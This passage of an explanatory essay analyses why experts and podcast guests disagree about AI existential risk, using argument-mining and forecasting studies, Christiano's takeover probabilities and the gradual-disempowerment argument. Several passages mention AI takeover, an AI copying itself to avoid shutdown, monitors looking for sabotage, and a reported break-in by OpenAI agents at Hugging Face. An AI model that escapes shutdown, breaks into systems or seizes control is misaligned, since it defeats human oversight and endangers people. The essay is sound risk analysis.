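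In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where people's arguments about AI risk diverge. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, covering April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, including 209 about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Of those 209, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

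The models then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, over 9,000 pairs, and found that 82 per cent of the pairs had incompatible conclusions. For these pairs, they listed the clashing premises and identified the "root" clashes, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. About 40 per cent of the root clashes concerned what causes what, 26 per cent what will happen, 19 per cent present facts, and only 11 per cent values. Optimists and pessimists both want humanity to survive and mostly accept the same facts about current AI.

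Disagreement about takeoff could be classed as disagreement about causes or about forecasts, so those figures don't measure it separately. The catalogue of arguments by theme comes closer to doing so.

| Theme | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people can align and control AI | 29 | 35 | 30% |
| How quickly decisive capability can emerge | 21 | 35 | 26% |
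| Whether AI will protect or replace humanity | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| Whether precaution is premature or overdue | 19 | 13 | 15% |
| Whether the danger is human misuse | 12 | 16 | 13% |

Takeoff is therefore one of the two largest themes, but it covers only about a quarter of the arguments. Even that share is an overcount, because it includes arguments about other questions. The most common optimistic argument under this heading is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is mainly a claim about when superintelligence will arrive. Another argument under it is that AI gives little help with biological weapons. Fewer than 30 of the 216 arguments depend on self-improvement, sudden arrival or a pace too fast for safety work.

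One pair of guests fits the common explanation much better. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fridman that AI would improve gradually and that people would develop countermeasures along the way. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that is at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them and that would block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements between the two men. One was about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four others followed from it.

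Settling that question would still leave LeCun and Yampolskiy with two independent disagreements. LeCun thinks many well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. They also disagree about whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a danger that people can't recover from. Both disagreements are about how risky each kind of takeoff would be, and they would matter even if AI improved slowly.

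The study is seriously limited for this purpose because it counts how often guests make an argument, and an argument that one person mentions briefly may carry more weight than ten others. The models also didn't calculate how much a guest's estimate would change if a premise changed. Fridman's guests are prominent people, many from technology, and may not represent the wider range of expert opinion.

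### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI, and asked them for probabilities of catastrophe. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The study is useful for examining whether discussion could explain or close the gap.

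Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups hardly changed their views, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and had moderated video calls in pairs. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. In an earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion also left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before (Karger, Rosenberg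 and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Six worried participants lowered their estimates. The most common reason, cited by three of them, was that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. The other three gave different reasons or none. A more hopeful view of how society will respond mainly lowers the estimated risk within each kind of takeoff, though a slowdown would also make a fast takeoff less likely.

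Takeoff speed still seems to be part of the disagreement. In their March 2024 summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the worried group. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

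That difference is only partly about how fast AI improves, because power also depends on what people let AI do. A commenter on the summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people took advice from AI systems that truly represented their interests. A sceptic could expect superhuman AI by 2100 and still expect people to keep power for centuries.

The sceptics' estimate is so low that takeoff speed could explain the gap only if they considered a fast takeoff almost impossible. Suppose a sceptic whose overall estimate is 0.12 per cent gives a fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance. They can then put the risk of catastrophe in a fast takeoff at no more than 2.4 per cent, since 5 per cent of 2.4 per cent is 0.12 per cent. Even if they became certain of a fast takeoff, their estimate would still be far below the worried group's 20 per cent. To reach 20 per cent by changing their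 mind only about speed, they must have started by giving a fast takeoff a chance of 0.6 per cent or less. Some sceptics may have thought it that unlikely, given that they gave a date as distant as 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI is far more capable than people as one of four main long-term sources of disagreement. The other three are how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. These three all concern how dangerous highly capable AI would be.

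The two groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including the deaths of half of humanity and very low well-being. The worried group put the chance of at least one of these harms at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. This suggests that timing accounts for some of the original gap, since the worried group expected most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics thought it was spread over the whole period. The wider definition also narrowed the gap, because many sceptics thought AI could do terrible harm without killing everyone.

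The project's main aim was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff proposed about 250, and participants forecast the most promising 33. For each one, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did, the same split as in Anna's case. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

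The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes. These are some of the signs people would watch to see whether a takeoff had begun, so early evidence about speed may resolve less of the disagreement than both sides hope. The earlier tournament had a similar result. Its experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and its superforecasters in 2035 (AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025). That difference was modest, but the experts' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 per cent, while the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent.

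Beliefs about takeoff speed and danger may also have a common cause. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will probably expect a slow takeoff, and low risk whatever the speed. A survey could then find that people who expect a fast takeoff are more worried, even if that expectation did not cause their worry.

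### High risk without a jump

Christiano shows that someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still be very worried. In 2023, five years after his essay on takeoff speeds, he published rough probabilities, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out as a tree.

- He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. This included a 7 per cent chance that the AI people build doesn't take over but builds smarter AI that eventually does.
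- He put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years at 46 per cent.

These outcomes overlap, so the figures don't add up to a total. Preventing every AI takeover would remove less than half of his 46 per cent, because nine points come from other causes of mass death and 15 from other lasting mistakes during a period of rapid change.

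Christiano warned that his numbers were best guesses and could change from day to day. He also thought the chance of takeover would be about 50 per cent if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it. The difference between that and his 22 per cent estimate comes from efforts to prevent takeover, since his view of takeoff is the same in both. William MacAskill's view is nearly the reverse of Christiano's. He expects fairly fast progress but is more hopeful about surviving it.

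*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor an AI that seizes power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less need to please its citizens. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, for example when companies run largely by AI use their wealth to influence laws.

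In this case, having last year's AI check this year's would help very little, because people would lose control through many decisions that each seemed sensible at the time. The capability gap between generations could be small, every model could do what its owner asked, and a monitor looking for sabotage would find none.

A slow pace does give people more time to respond. They could vote for laws that keep important decisions in human hands, or share out the ownership of AI so that everybody has an income and some influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the longer people waited, the less power they would have to insist on such measures. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much institutions' treatment of people depends on needing their work. The argument is also fairly rare in public debate. Koçak and colleagues found 14 podcast arguments that a superintelligence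 with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, but only two that people would lose their agency as AI took over their decisions and roles.

### Changes of mind in 2026

If takeoff speed drives estimates of catastrophe, evidence like the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic should raise them. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The reported acceleration changed many people's forecasts of speed, which surprised Zvi. He made only minor changes to his own forecasts because he had already made major ones, and he thought anyone who needed a large update had made a mistake earlier.

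These reactions were mainly about dates and pace. To tell whether the chance of catastrophe moved too, we would need the same people's estimates from before and after the report, which nobody seems to have collected. We can still use the calculation to see whose estimates should have changed. If the news raised someone's chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, a person with Anna's other beliefs would go from 22 to 30 per cent. Zvi expects a takeoff at this pace to go badly and probably kill everyone, so his estimate was probably already high. Someone who sees a 3 per cent risk in a fast takeoff and 1 per cent in a slow one would go from 1.6 to 2 per cent.

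Policy views changed more visibly. Amodei now wants developers to slow down, partly because of the pace of progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer to strengthen defences. These positions don't show how likely either side thinks a catastrophe is, since people can support a slowdown because they are more afraid or because they think it would now do more good.

The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might be a better test of the sceptics than any evidence about takeoff speed. Theoretical arguments didn't usually persuade the institute's sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The break-in is close to what they asked for, though it may not meet the exact terms of the question about copying and avoiding shutdown. It is also evidence about how well people can control current AI, whatever the speed of takeoff.

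Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. The forecasting project found one other influence on both groups, which was whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. If so, METR's report could eventually affect estimates of catastrophe indirectly, by leading well-known researchers to revise their forecasts, which others then follow.
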